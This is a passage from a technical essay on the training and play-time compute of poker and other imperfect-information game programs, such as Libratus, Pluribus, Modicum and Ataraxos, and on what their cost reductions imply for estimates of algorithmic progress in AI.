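There were commercial reasons too. Most of the code came from Sandholm's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which had licensed it exclusively to two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot. Both authors disclose in the paper that they had a financial interest in these companies.

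The pseudocode covers the training loop and the nested search, so other researchers can build a similar program. They can't check how strong the original was, because that would require playing new hands against it or searching its strategy for weaknesses.

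## How large was the saving, and where did it come from?

Pluribus used about 1,200 times fewer core hours before play than the usual figure for Libratus. But the two programs played different games, so this ratio doesn't reliably show how much the methods improved. Modicum and Baby Tartanian8 played the same game, and Modicum narrowly won their match after using about 2,900 times fewer core hours. In both cases, most of the saving probably came from search during play, which made a much coarser blueprint good enough.

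### What seven programs cost

| Program | Year | Game | Core hours before play | Memory | Hardware during play | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 2015 | two-player limit | 7.9 million | 11 TB, on disk | table lookup | exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 2016 | two-player no-limit | 2 million | 18 TB | table lookup | won the 2016 computer competition |
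| DeepStack | 2016 | two-player no-limit | over 1 million | – | – | beat 33 professionals by 492 mbb/g |
| Libratus | 2017 | two-player no-limit | 6 million for the blueprint, 15 million by the usual count | 25 TB | 1,400 cores | beat four top specialists by 147 mbb/g and Baby Tartanian8 by 63 |
| Slumbot | 2018 | two-player no-limit | 250,000 | 2 TB | table lookup | won the 2018 computer competition |
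| Modicum | 2018 | two-player no-limit | 700 | 16 GB | 4 cores | beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 mbb/g and Slumbot by 11 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | six-player no-limit | 12,400 | under 512 GB | 28 cores | beat professionals by 48 mbb/g |

The compute used for Cepheus is not comparable with the other figures, because it went toward a guarantee against perfect opponents in a far smaller game. The DeepStack figure comes from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, a paper by a rival team.

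### From Libratus to Pluribus

Libratus used 15 million core hours and Pluribus used 12,400, a 1,210-fold reduction. Libratus played its match in January 2017 and Pluribus in June 2019, 29 months later, so the reduction is equivalent to 10.2 halvings, or one every 2.8 months.

The ratio depends heavily on which core hours one counts for Libratus. In the slides for his doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown puts Libratus's training at 3 million core hours. That is half the 6 million that Brown and Sandholm reported for the blueprint in 2017, probably because it leaves out the idle cores.

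| What the Libratus figure covers | Core hours | Ratio to Pluribus | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the match | 25 million | 2,000 | 2.6 months |
| The usual figure | 15 million | 1,200 | 2.8 months |
| Blueprint, counting idle cores | 6 million | 480 | 3.3 months |
| Blueprint, working cores only | 3 million | 240 | 3.7 months |

Pluribus's 12,400 core hours cover a single blueprint run on a machine with no idle cores, so the last row is a fair comparison. The halving time depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so it changes much less than the ratio does.

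The drop looks larger in dollars than in core hours because the two cost estimates use different prices. Brown estimates that training Libratus cost about $100,000, almost 700 times the $144 for Pluribus. His figure works out to 3.3 cents per core hour, while the Pluribus estimate is based on discounted cloud prices of 1.2 cents.

Even the ratio of 240 doesn't isolate the effect of better methods, because the two programs solved different problems. Pluribus had five opponents, which made its game far larger. It also started each hand with 100 big blinds instead of 200, but this made the game only a little smaller, because a called pot-sized bet triples the pot, so doubling the stacks leaves room for less than one more such bet.

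Libratus and Pluribus never played each other, and their win rates are not comparable. Libratus may have met a higher standard, since it beat every one of its opponents and Pluribus did not clearly beat Loeliger. If so, some of Libratus's extra computing went into meeting that standard.

Development runs add more uncertainty, because the usual figure for Libratus probably includes many of them and the Pluribus figure includes none.

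Compute also didn't fall at the steady rate that a halving time suggests. There was one very large drop, when programs began to search from early in the hand, and no further halving after that. Claudico took 2 to 3 million core hours in 2015, Baby Tartanian8 took 2 million in 2016, and the Libratus blueprint took 3 to 6 million. Modicum then needed only 700. Pluribus took 18 times as much as Modicum, and DecisionHoldem, a two-player program from 2022, took about 4,000 core hours.

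### From Baby Tartanian8 to Modicum

Modicum offers a cleaner comparison because it played the same game as Baby Tartanian8, with the same stacks, and beat it by 6 ± 5 mbb/g. Baby Tartanian8 used two million core hours and Modicum used 700, a ratio of about 2,900. Computing the values for Modicum's stopping points brings its total to just under 1,000 core hours, so the ratio is at least 2,000. Memory fell by a factor of about 1,100. The programs appeared about two years apart, which would give a compute halving time of roughly two months, but this too describes a single drop.

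The size of the saving also depends on which opponent Modicum is compared with. Slumbot used an eighth as many core hours as Baby Tartanian8, so Modicum's saving relative to Slumbot is only about 360-fold. Slumbot was the weaker of the two, losing to Baby Tartanian8 by 36 ± 12 mbb/g according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

Part of the saving required no new method. Modicum's blueprint came from standard MCCFR and existing ways of grouping hands. Without search, it lost to Slumbot by only 11 ± 8 mbb/g, even though Slumbot had used 360 times as many core hours. Anyone willing to accept that loss could therefore have had most of that saving by computing a smaller table.

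The same blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 mbb/g, so larger tables did add some strength. But each small gain from precomputation takes an enormous amount of computing, so getting the same gain any other way saves an enormous amount. This is one reason the ratio is so large.

The ratio is larger still for Libratus, whose blueprint took over 4,000 times as many core hours as Modicum's, even counting only the working cores. But Libratus was also the stronger program, so this ratio doesn't measure the compute saved at equal strength.

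### How much could hardware explain?

Faster chips explain almost none of the drop in compute from Libratus to Pluribus, since both ran on Bridges and used nodes of the same size during play. Brown and Sandholm trained Pluribus on a different kind of node, but the processors in both kinds were from the same Intel generation.

Pluribus's whole blueprint fit on one machine during training, while the Libratus computation was spread over 196 nodes that had to exchange data. This may have made each of Pluribus's core hours more productive, although nobody has published a measurement. Any such gain would still count mostly as a gain from better methods, because the blueprint had to be small to fit on one machine.

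Faster hardware can explain little of the saving, because Baby Tartanian8 and Modicum were only two years apart. They may have used different processors, but even if Modicum's cores were twice as fast, the ratio would still be over 1,400 after adjusting for that.

Comparisons with Claudico need more care because it ran on Blacklight, an older supercomputer. Feldman reports that Bridges was 33 times faster than Blacklight. But that figure compares the whole machines, and much of the difference may come from the number of processors, which core hours already account for.

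### What each technique contributed

Brown and Sandholm estimated how much several of Pluribus's techniques saved:

| Technique | Estimated factor | What it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-limited search | at least 100,000 | computation and memory |
| Linear weighting | about 3 | time to compute the blueprint |
| Changes to pruning | about 2 | time to compute the blueprint |
| Unsafe instead of safe search | about 4 | time per search during play |
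| Allocating memory only when needed | more than 2 | memory before play |

The factors for depth-limited search, linear weighting and pruning multiply to 600,000, far more than 1,200, mainly because they don't use Libratus as the baseline. The factor of 100,000 compares Pluribus with an imaginary six-player program that searches to the end of the hand, which would have had a much larger problem to solve than Libratus did. Brown and Sandholm say each additional player makes subgames exponentially larger. They think useful search on the second betting round with more than three players would probably be infeasible without a depth limit.

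If all three factors applied to the blueprint, the older methods would have needed 12,400 × 600,000 = 7.4 billion core hours, about 500 times the usual figure for Libratus. Moving from two players to six would then have increased the computation needed by a factor of about 500. This is only a consistency check, because the factor for depth-limited search also covers memory and computation during play.

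A factor of 100,000 is plausible for search itself. In a shortened two-player game, stopping the search one betting round early made the subgame about 10,000 times smaller. Pluribus often stopped with two or three rounds left and more than two players in the hand, so its subgames probably shrank by more.

If we start from Libratus instead, linear weighting and the pruning changes together account for a factor of 6. They would reduce the computation for Libratus's blueprint from 3 million core hours to 500,000, which is still 40 times what Pluribus used. The rest of the drop must come mainly from Pluribus's much coarser grouping of hands, which worked because Pluribus searched from the second round on.

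The smaller factors are uncertain too. The estimated factor of 3 for linear weighting comes from experiments on two-player subgames. It may not apply to the whole Pluribus run, because Pluribus used this weighting only for the first 400 of about 11,600 minutes. The factor of 2 for pruning covers only the improvements over the pruning in Libratus.

None of these figures comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one technique and measures the effect. Brown and Sandholm say that such tests would have been too expensive because luck plays a large part in no-limit poker and experiments against people take a lot of time and money. Their own match had a standard error of 25 mbb/g after 10,000 hands, and reducing it to 5 would have taken 250,000 hands. At the same speed of play and rate of pay, that would mean 300 days and $1.25 million for each version tested.

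Matches between versions of the program would have taken far fewer resources. At 20 seconds per hand on 28 cores, 250,000 hands take about 39,000 core hours, roughly three times as many as the blueprint took. Such matches could have shown how much strength each technique added, though not how well each version would do against people. Converting that strength into core hours saved would also have required blueprints of several sizes.

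### Computing moved from training to play

Modicum's 700 core hours leave out the computation it does at the table. Baby Tartanian8 only looks up its moves, while Modicum searches for an average of 20 seconds per hand on four cores, or 80 core-seconds. The 2 million core hours that it saved before play equal 7.2 billion core-seconds, so it could play

7.2 billion / 80 = 90 million hands

before using up the saving. That is about one and a half times the lifetime of play that Bowling and colleagues assumed when they defined a solved game. Compared with Slumbot, the saving would last about 11 million hands.

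For research, the saving is real, but it shrinks as the program plays more. In a match of 120,000 hands, the length of Libratus's match, Modicum's search would take about 2,700 core hours, nearly four times as much as its blueprint. That would bring the total to about 3,400 core hours and reduce the saving over Baby Tartanian8 from 2,900-fold to about 600-fold. A poker site that ran 1,000 games at once without a break would use up the whole saving in three weeks.

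Pluribus used less computation than Libratus both before and during play. Libratus used up to 25 core hours per hand. Pluribus used 28 cores for 20 seconds per hand, or 0.16 core hours, which Brown and Sandholm measured in games where copies of Pluribus played all six seats. Computation per hand therefore fell by a factor of up to about 160. After about 80,000 hands, Pluribus's searches would still have taken more core hours in total than computing its blueprint.

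### Is 20 seconds of search worth a 100,000-fold larger model?

Brown said in a 2024 talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That is much more than the 2,900-fold saving in the match between Modicum and Baby Tartanian8.

Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, includes a chart of how search improves play in "a medium-sized poker game" and credits it to his 2017 paper with Sandholm on subgame solving. That paper measured exploitability for blueprints with different numbers of card groups on the last betting round, both with and without search. The last column below shows the best search method, starting from the coarsest blueprint:

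| Exploitability (mbb/g) | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups (20,000 in the three-round game) | 200 groups plus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large two-round game | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 49.1 |
| Three-round game | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 | 113.3 |

In the large two-round game, search with 200 groups did nearly as well as a blueprint with 30,000. Interpolation between the columns implies that a blueprint would need about 110 times as many groups to match search. The same calculation for the small two-round game gives a factor of about 140, and both factors are far below 100,000.

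The saving could be much larger in the three-round game. Using 100 times as many groups only halved exploitability there, while search reduced it to a sixth. No blueprint that Brown and Sandholm tested came close to matching search, so estimating the saving requires extrapolation. If exploitability kept falling at the average rate between 200 and 20,000 groups, a blueprint would need about 36 million groups to match search, 180,000 times as many as the 200-group blueprint. At the slower rate between 2,000 and 20,000 groups, it would need more groups than the game has distinct hands.

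The trend can't continue that far, because the last round of this game has 55 million distinct hands, and a blueprint that kept them all separate would lose nothing to grouping. Search is therefore worth between 100 and 276,000 times as many groups, and the published results don't narrow the range further. About 100,000 falls within this range, but that figure would have to come from extrapolation or unpublished measurements.

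The number of groups is also only a rough proxy for model size or training length. These games have few bet sizes, and the program searched only once per hand, on the last round. The tables list how exploitable the strategies were but not the search times.

Match results in the full game give no firmer figure. Search improved the Libratus blueprint's result against Baby Tartanian8 from −8 to +63 mbb/g, a gain of 71. Two other matches allow rough estimates of how much more precomputation would have produced the same gain. Baby Tartanian8 used eight times as many core hours as Slumbot and beat it by 36 mbb/g, or 12 for each doubling. At that rate, a gain of 71 mbb/g would take about 60 times as much computing. Baby Tartanian8's win over Modicum's blueprint works out to only 5 mbb/g per doubling, which would mean about 20,000 times as much. The programs also differed in design, so neither rate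 is reliable.

Modicum's match against Baby Tartanian8 is the closest published test of the claim, because Modicum searched for about 20 seconds per hand. It narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, whose table had taken 2,900 times as many core hours to compute as Modicum's blueprint. The true factor may be higher, because Modicum won and because larger tables were bringing such small gains, but no published match shows a factor of 100,000.

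## Do the savings carry over to other games and to general learning methods?

Since 2025, programs have beaten the best human players at games with far more hidden information than poker, and one cost only a few thousand dollars to train. But most of these programs don't use the methods that made Pluribus cheap to train. Earlier attempts to generalize those methods probably took more computing than Pluribus did.

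### What poker makes easy

CFR requires an exact specification of the rules. The program deals the cards, plays both sides and adds up the payoffs, so it must have the odds of every card and the payoff of every ending. These are available in poker but not in a business negotiation. The other programs in this section also trained on exact simulators, so none of them removes this requirement.

Poker players also have few possible private hands. For each of six players, Pluribus tracked the probability of each of 1,326 possible hands, fewer than 8,000 numbers in all. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements at more than 10³³. Storing a probability for each arrangement, at one byte each, would take more than a billion yottabytes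 per player.

CFR tables have the same problem because they need separate entries for every private holding. Poker programs grouped similar hands, which worked because hand strength is a natural measure of similarity. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, points out that such grouping takes a lot of expert knowledge and isn't possible in many other games.

In Texas hold'em, bets are public and a player's hidden cards never change during a hand, so after each bet everyone can update the same list of probabilities for the cards that player might hold. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) studied a harder case, the board game Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a fugitive around London and see his position only on certain turns. His hidden position depends on his choices, so the detectives have to reason about moves they never saw.

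Hidden moves also complicate safe search, which depends on what the opponent could have earned with each possible holding. DeepStack and Libratus could take these values from their previous search, because it always covered the opponent's next bet. In Scotland Yard, the previous search may not include the current situation, so the program has to start again from the closest situation that search did include.

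Finally, poker hands are short. External sampling explores every action of one player, so with three actions per decision, a hand with five decisions has 3⁵ = 243 lines of play to explore. A game with 200 decisions would have about 10⁹⁵. Errors can also add up when a program searches again at each decision. For a program that solves one subgame at the start and D more during play, Schmid and colleagues proved that

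exploitability ≤ (5D + 2) × (bound on the error of one search)

The multiplier is 27 for five further searches and 1,002 for 200. Stratego games often last hundreds of moves.

### Deep CFR

Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced both the regret table and the card groups with a neural network. On each iteration, the program samples parts of the game tree with external sampling, choosing actions by regret matching on the network's estimates. It saves the sampled regrets in a memory that holds up to 40 million entries per player. Once the memory is full, random replacement keeps a fair sample of all iterations. The program then trains a new network from scratch to predict the average saved regret of each action. An average works as well as a sum because regret matching uses only the ratios between regrets. At the end of the run, the program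 trains a second network to predict the average strategy.

The main test of Deep CFR was a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The game has over a billion infosets, about 10,000 for each of the network's 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/g, summed over the two seats, about the same as a table with 3.6 million groups built using experts' methods.

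Deep CFR needed a hundred to a thousand times fewer samples than a table that kept all distinct hands separate. It didn't necessarily need less computing, because training the network took most of the running time. Each retraining went through 40 million examples, a step that a table doesn't need. Brown and colleagues report no core hours, so nobody can compare Deep CFR's total computing with that of Pluribus.

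In full limit hold'em, Deep CFR lost by 11 mbb/g to a table with 330 million groups and beat one with 3.3 million groups by 6 mbb/g. In 2007, a program with about as many groups as the larger table beat professionals by roughly 52 mbb/g. Deep CFR was therefore probably strong enough to compete with professionals at limit hold'em, but the Deep CFR paper did not test it on no-limit.

Steinberger later removed the second network. His version keeps the regret networks from past iterations and picks one at random to play with. This produces the average strategy without the approximation error that the second network added. His version was less exploitable than Deep CFR and beat it in direct play.

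### ReBeL

Deep CFR does not search during play. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduces ReBeL, a program that searches during both play and training. The paper explains the idea with a simple card game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise.

Suppose only a referee can see the cards. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to take each action with each possible card. The referee looks at her actual card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities she announced for that card. Everyone hears the announcement, so everyone can use the action to update the probabilities of all the cards. All the players now have the same information, but the best strategies are the same as in the ordinary game.

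A program can therefore treat poker somewhat like chess, but with a much more complicated "position" made up of the public information and both players' probabilities. In this small game, a position includes 104 probabilities and a move consists of 156. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that giving the network a player's actual card instead would not work, because her opponent can't base his play on a card he doesn't see.

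During training, ReBeL plays against itself. It solves the current betting round with CFR, using its network to estimate the values at the end of the round. It adds the solution to the network's training data, then moves to one of the stopping points and repeats the process. DeepStack learned instead from randomly generated situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. They tried training a network on random beliefs for a game with only the last two betting rounds, and it learned nothing useful.

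ReBeL also has a simpler form of safe search. It picks a random iteration of its search and proceeds as if everyone had been playing that iteration's strategy. The strategy from one iteration may be poor, but over many hands the random choices average out to an approximate equilibrium, so ReBeL doesn't need the augmented subgames that Libratus used.

ReBeL almost certainly used more computing than Pluribus, even though its game had two players instead of six. It generated its training data on 90 machines with eight GPUs each. Even if an hour on a GPU counts as only one core hour, those 720 GPUs would have passed Pluribus's 12,400 core hours in about 17 hours. To finish within that time, ReBeL would have had to complete each of its 1,750 training rounds, with 2.56 million examples per round, in about 35 seconds.

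In two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g and Baby Tartanian8 by 9, with standard errors of 5 and 4. It also beat Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had played Libratus, by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 with a standard error of 78, so these results don't show which program was better.

The extra training had benefits during play. ReBeL takes less than 2 seconds per hand on average, compared with 20 seconds for Modicum and Pluribus, and it can play with any stack between 50 and 250 big blinds. It uses no card groups, but Brown and colleagues manually chose up to eight possible actions for each decision.

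### Student of Games

Student of Games extends this approach to games with no hidden information. Its search, growing-tree CFR, starts with a small tree and alternates between updating the regrets in the tree and adding new situations that play is likely to reach, according to its network and current strategy. The network estimates a value and a strategy for each possible holding. It learns from the outcomes of self-play games and from separate searches of situations that came up in earlier searches.

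For chess and Go, Schmid and colleagues trained AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games without hidden information, on 3,500 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips). They used a similar amount of hardware for Student of Games. If its poker run was on the same scale, it would have passed Pluribus's total core hours in under four hours, again counting each chip-hour as one core hour.

In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot by only 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands, compared with 45 for ReBeL and 176 for Supremus. One likely reason is that it considered only one raise size per hand, drawn at random between half the pot and the full pot. Still, local best response, limited to folding and calling, lost 434 mbb/g to Student of Games, about as much as it had lost to DeepStack.

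In Go, Student of Games won 2 of 400 games against a strong version of AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search in games where nothing is hidden. In Scotland Yard, Student of Games won 55 percent of its games against the previous best program, even when that program ran 10 million simulations per search.

Both ReBeL and Student of Games therefore needed less knowledge of poker than Pluribus but probably more computing. Their networks take a probability for every possible private holding as input, so they still need a game where, as in poker, those holdings are few enough to list. This makes them unusable for a game like Stratego.

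### Stratego with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, which avoids the problem by neither searching nor tracking beliefs. Its neural network takes the board and recent moves as input and directly outputs an action.

Ordinary self-play can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat rock then has to learn to beat paper. DeepNash prevents this by penalizing each player for moving away from a reference strategy. With the penalty, learning settles on a stable strategy, though not yet an equilibrium of the original game. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, these strategies approach an equilibrium.

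Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a program that learns by self-play but also searches. Its training starts with large changes to its strategy and a strong pull towards random play, and reduces both over time. If the pull weakened too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws likely arrangements from this network instead of listing all 10³³. For each candidate move, it plays out possible continuations from these arrangements and estimates the results. It then adjusts its strategy for the current move the same way it does in training.

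| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Search during play | none | 1,000 continuations, 40 moves deep |
| Training games | about 5 billion | 163 million |
| Training cost | about 500 times as much | a few thousand dollars |
| Human opponents | ranked players on the Gravon website | Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion |
| Result | won 42 of 50 games | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |

DeepNash scored 84 percent and Ataraxos 85 percent, with draws counted as half. But DeepNash's result put it third in Gravon's rankings, behind two humans, while Ataraxos's score came against Niemeijer, who has spent more weeks ranked first in the world than anyone else. He played his 20 games over three weeks and could look for weaknesses in a program that did not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

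Ataraxos trained on 16 H100 GPUs for a week, and its belief network trained on four H100s for another four days, about 3,100 GPU hours in total. This cost a few thousand dollars, still perhaps 20 times as much as the $144 run for Pluribus.

The 500-fold drop from DeepNash to Ataraxos is in cost, so cheaper and faster chips probably account for part of it. Ataraxos also used about 100 times fewer training examples, which is not a result of better chips. The remaining factor of five would come from both the chips and a fast simulator that runs entirely on GPUs. Ataraxos is also the stronger player, so the cost of matching DeepNash's strength probably fell by more than 500-fold.

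The same approach produced the first program to beat top humans at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, and the best results so far in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. For two-player Hanabi, it used about a hundredth of the computing that the previous best program needed. So combining search during play with a strategy trained using little computing also works in other games, although Ataraxos replaced both the CFR tables and the full lists of beliefs.

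### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Poker searches start from the public cards and bets, but here the players have almost no information in common, because each sees a different part of the board and doesn't know exactly what the other can see.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents a search method that doesn't need this shared starting point. The program that uses it, Obscuro, was significantly stronger than the previous best program and than human players, including the world's best. Obscuro is closer to Libratus and Pluribus than Ataraxos is, because it depends on solving for a strategy during play.

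### Do other games need CFR at all?

Ataraxos learns with a policy gradient method, which plays games with its current strategy, then makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Researchers long believed that such methods fail when information is hidden. Schmid and colleagues tested several general learning methods on Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game, and found that some were much more exploitable than others. DQN and Q-learning, which learn the value of each action, remained exploitable for about 900 and 1,300 mbb/g, while the best policy gradient program got down to 78.

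*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) is a far larger comparison of generic policy gradient methods with neural network methods based on CFR and on two other game-theoretic approaches. It covers more than 7,000 training runs on five large games for which exploitability could be calculated exactly. None of the specialized approaches did better than the generic ones.

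This is strong evidence against assuming that a learning program needs CFR. It applies less to table-based programs with search, such as Libratus and Pluribus, because the comparison covered methods that train neural networks. Several of the researchers also worked on Ataraxos, so the two results don't come from independent groups.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) adds support from another group. It used a plain policy gradient method for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack. The program trained for seven days on four GPUs, or 672 GPU hours. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and it ranked first on the public ladder every week for two months.

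Both this program and Ataraxos saved time by training only on the moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. In Ataraxos, this made each round of training 2.5 times faster and improved the final strategy. Straka and colleagues report that it halved the time each round took in their program.

These methods give up the provable limit that a CFR table puts on how much a program will lose, though that limit can be very loose. In games as large as Stratego, nobody can calculate how exploitable a trained network is, so the evidence of its strength comes from matches.

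### Language models at the poker table

General language models are an extreme case of a general learning method, since nobody designed them to play poker. According to *PokerSkill*, published in May 2026, they contain a great deal of poker knowledge but play far worse than solver-based programs when prompted to choose actions directly.

Measuring the gap precisely takes many hands. *Game Arena* (2026) tests models at two-player no-limit hold'em and notes that the earlier benchmarks PokerBattle and PokerBench played about 3,800 and fewer than 2,000 hands per model, respectively. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand and no correction for luck, the margin of error is about ±410 mbb/g for 3,800 hands and ±570 for 2,000. Even the smaller margin is nearly three times Libratus's win rate against professionals, so tests of this size can identify very weak players but can't rank good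 ones.

*Game Arena* plays far more hands and deals the same cards again with the models' positions reversed, so that neither benefits from better cards. It also gives the models a record of earlier hands, to test whether they learn to exploit an opponent's habits.

Language models play poker much better with guidance from human experts. In *PokerSkill*, an ordinary program analyzes the situation and selects relevant advice from an expert-written library. This advice limits the model to reasonable actions, and the model chooses among them. Neither the expert rules nor the model is a strong player alone, but together they compete with programs that took millions of core hours to build. The model needs no poker training and never consults a solver.

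Using a language model saves computing before play but costs more during play. Pluribus's search costs about a fifth of a cent per hand at the cloud prices behind the 144-dollar estimate. A language model costs 7 to 30 cents per hand, roughly 35 to 150 times as much.

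## What do the poker results add to estimates of algorithmic progress?

The computation needed to match a strong two-player program fell by a factor of about 2,000 in two years, and no later program in the comparison needed less. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually give a steady yearly rate, and the poker results help show when such a rate is misleading.

### How researchers estimate a rate

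The simplest method is to fix a result, such as a score on a test, and record the least computation that reached it each year. With only two points,

halving time = months between them / log₂(earlier computation / later computation)

With more points, researchers fit a line to the logarithm of the computation.

Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six domains, including chess, factoring and machine learning, found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. The improvements were mostly small and formed fairly smooth curves. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation was needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less computation, a halving about every 15 months.

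Language models rarely reach exactly the same score, so Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a formula to hundreds of published models. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

Such estimates usually treat progress as a residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional formula:

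capability = A × training compute

Researchers observe capability and compute, and whatever compute doesn't explain goes into A. This makes A sensitive to anything else that changed along with compute. One critic, cited in the study by Gundlach and colleagues described below, argues that correcting for such changes could shrink the estimated gain for language models by about a factor of ten.

A more recent figure compares the cost of reaching a fixed target, the score of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. According to a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, a training program called nanochat can now beat that score for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year, but this reflects better hardware as well as better methods. Chip hours fell about 220-fold, from 5,376 to 24, and the price of a chip hour fell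 from $8 to $3. The newer chips also do more work per hour, so the gain from methods alone is smaller than 220-fold.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these rates assume that an improvement reduces computation by the same factor for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations cut computation by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7, so the innovations partly overlapped. Even including estimates from other research for innovations they didn't test, the total was under 100, far below 22,000.

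Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scales. The transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, needed about 8 times less computation at a lenient error target and 29 times less at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate:

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
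| Other innovations in the estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the total algorithmic gain might be only 20-fold. Moore's law would have brought a 32-fold hardware gain in ten years.

They therefore replace the single multiplier with a function. If the old method uses computation C, the new one matches it with C / f(C), and f may grow with C. The rate of progress then depends on which old method is the baseline. Their example is a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same additional technique. The efficiency gain grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

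The evidence isn't conclusive. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. Ho and colleagues also looked for changes in how error falls with scale and judged them negligible. But they modeled those changes as a gradual drift over the years, which is a poor fit for a single switch of architecture. This may explain part of the disagreement.

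*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows what is at stake with a simple line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

If better methods raise b, the whole line shifts and the reduction in compute is the same at every scale. If they raise k, the line gets steeper and the reduction grows with the target capability. The basic estimate in that paper assumes that only b changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that if algorithmic progress helps more at large scales, a sudden leap in algorithms would bring only limited gains until developers had enough compute to use the new algorithms.

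### Poker in a database of training compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, includes four poker programs in a table of training compute. One is SmooCT, a 2014 program from University College London, at 6.9 × 10¹⁶ operations. The others are DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus. Cepheus isn't in the table. Dividing Epoch AI's figures by the published core hours gives the speed that each conversion implies:

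| Program | Training compute (operations) | Core hours before play | Implied operations per core per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | over 1 million | under 4 billion |
| Libratus | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 15 million | 10 billion |
| Pluribus | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 12,400 | 1.5 billion |

Libratus and Pluribus used Intel processors of the same generation, so a sevenfold difference in speed per core is hard to justify. That difference turns a 1,200-fold drop in core hours into an 8,300-fold drop in operations. Even if the operation count for Libratus covers all 25 million core hours, including the match, the implied speed per core is still four times that of Pluribus.

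Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that when nobody has counted a program's operations, the group multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and by an assumed utilization, the fraction of that speed the program achieves. Utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent for large neural network runs, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a program that spends its time looking up table entries. Epoch AI treats its middle grade of estimate as accurate to within a factor of ten either way, so a sevenfold error is unsurprising for one entry. But it is large enough to distort a comparison between two programs. Comparing core hours instead avoids this error when the chips are similar.

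Studies of compute trends can also leave out poker programs. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* excluded systems that used far less computation than others of their time, and noted that these often came from newer domains such as poker. This filter makes sense for measuring how fast training compute grows, but in a study of algorithmic progress it would remove the systems that show the largest reductions in compute.

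### Two short series

The longest poker series tracks the size of the largest game solved. Bowling and colleagues chart it from 2003 and give the size of the game at three points, and the 2007 experiments by Zinkevich and colleagues add a fourth:

| Year | Game | Infosets | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em | 3.94 million | linear programming |
| 2007 | limit hold'em with ten card groups per round | 57 million | CFR with sampled cards |
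| 2012 | larger simplified limit hold'em | 38 billion | CFR |
| 2015 | full limit hold'em | 13.8 trillion | CFR+ |

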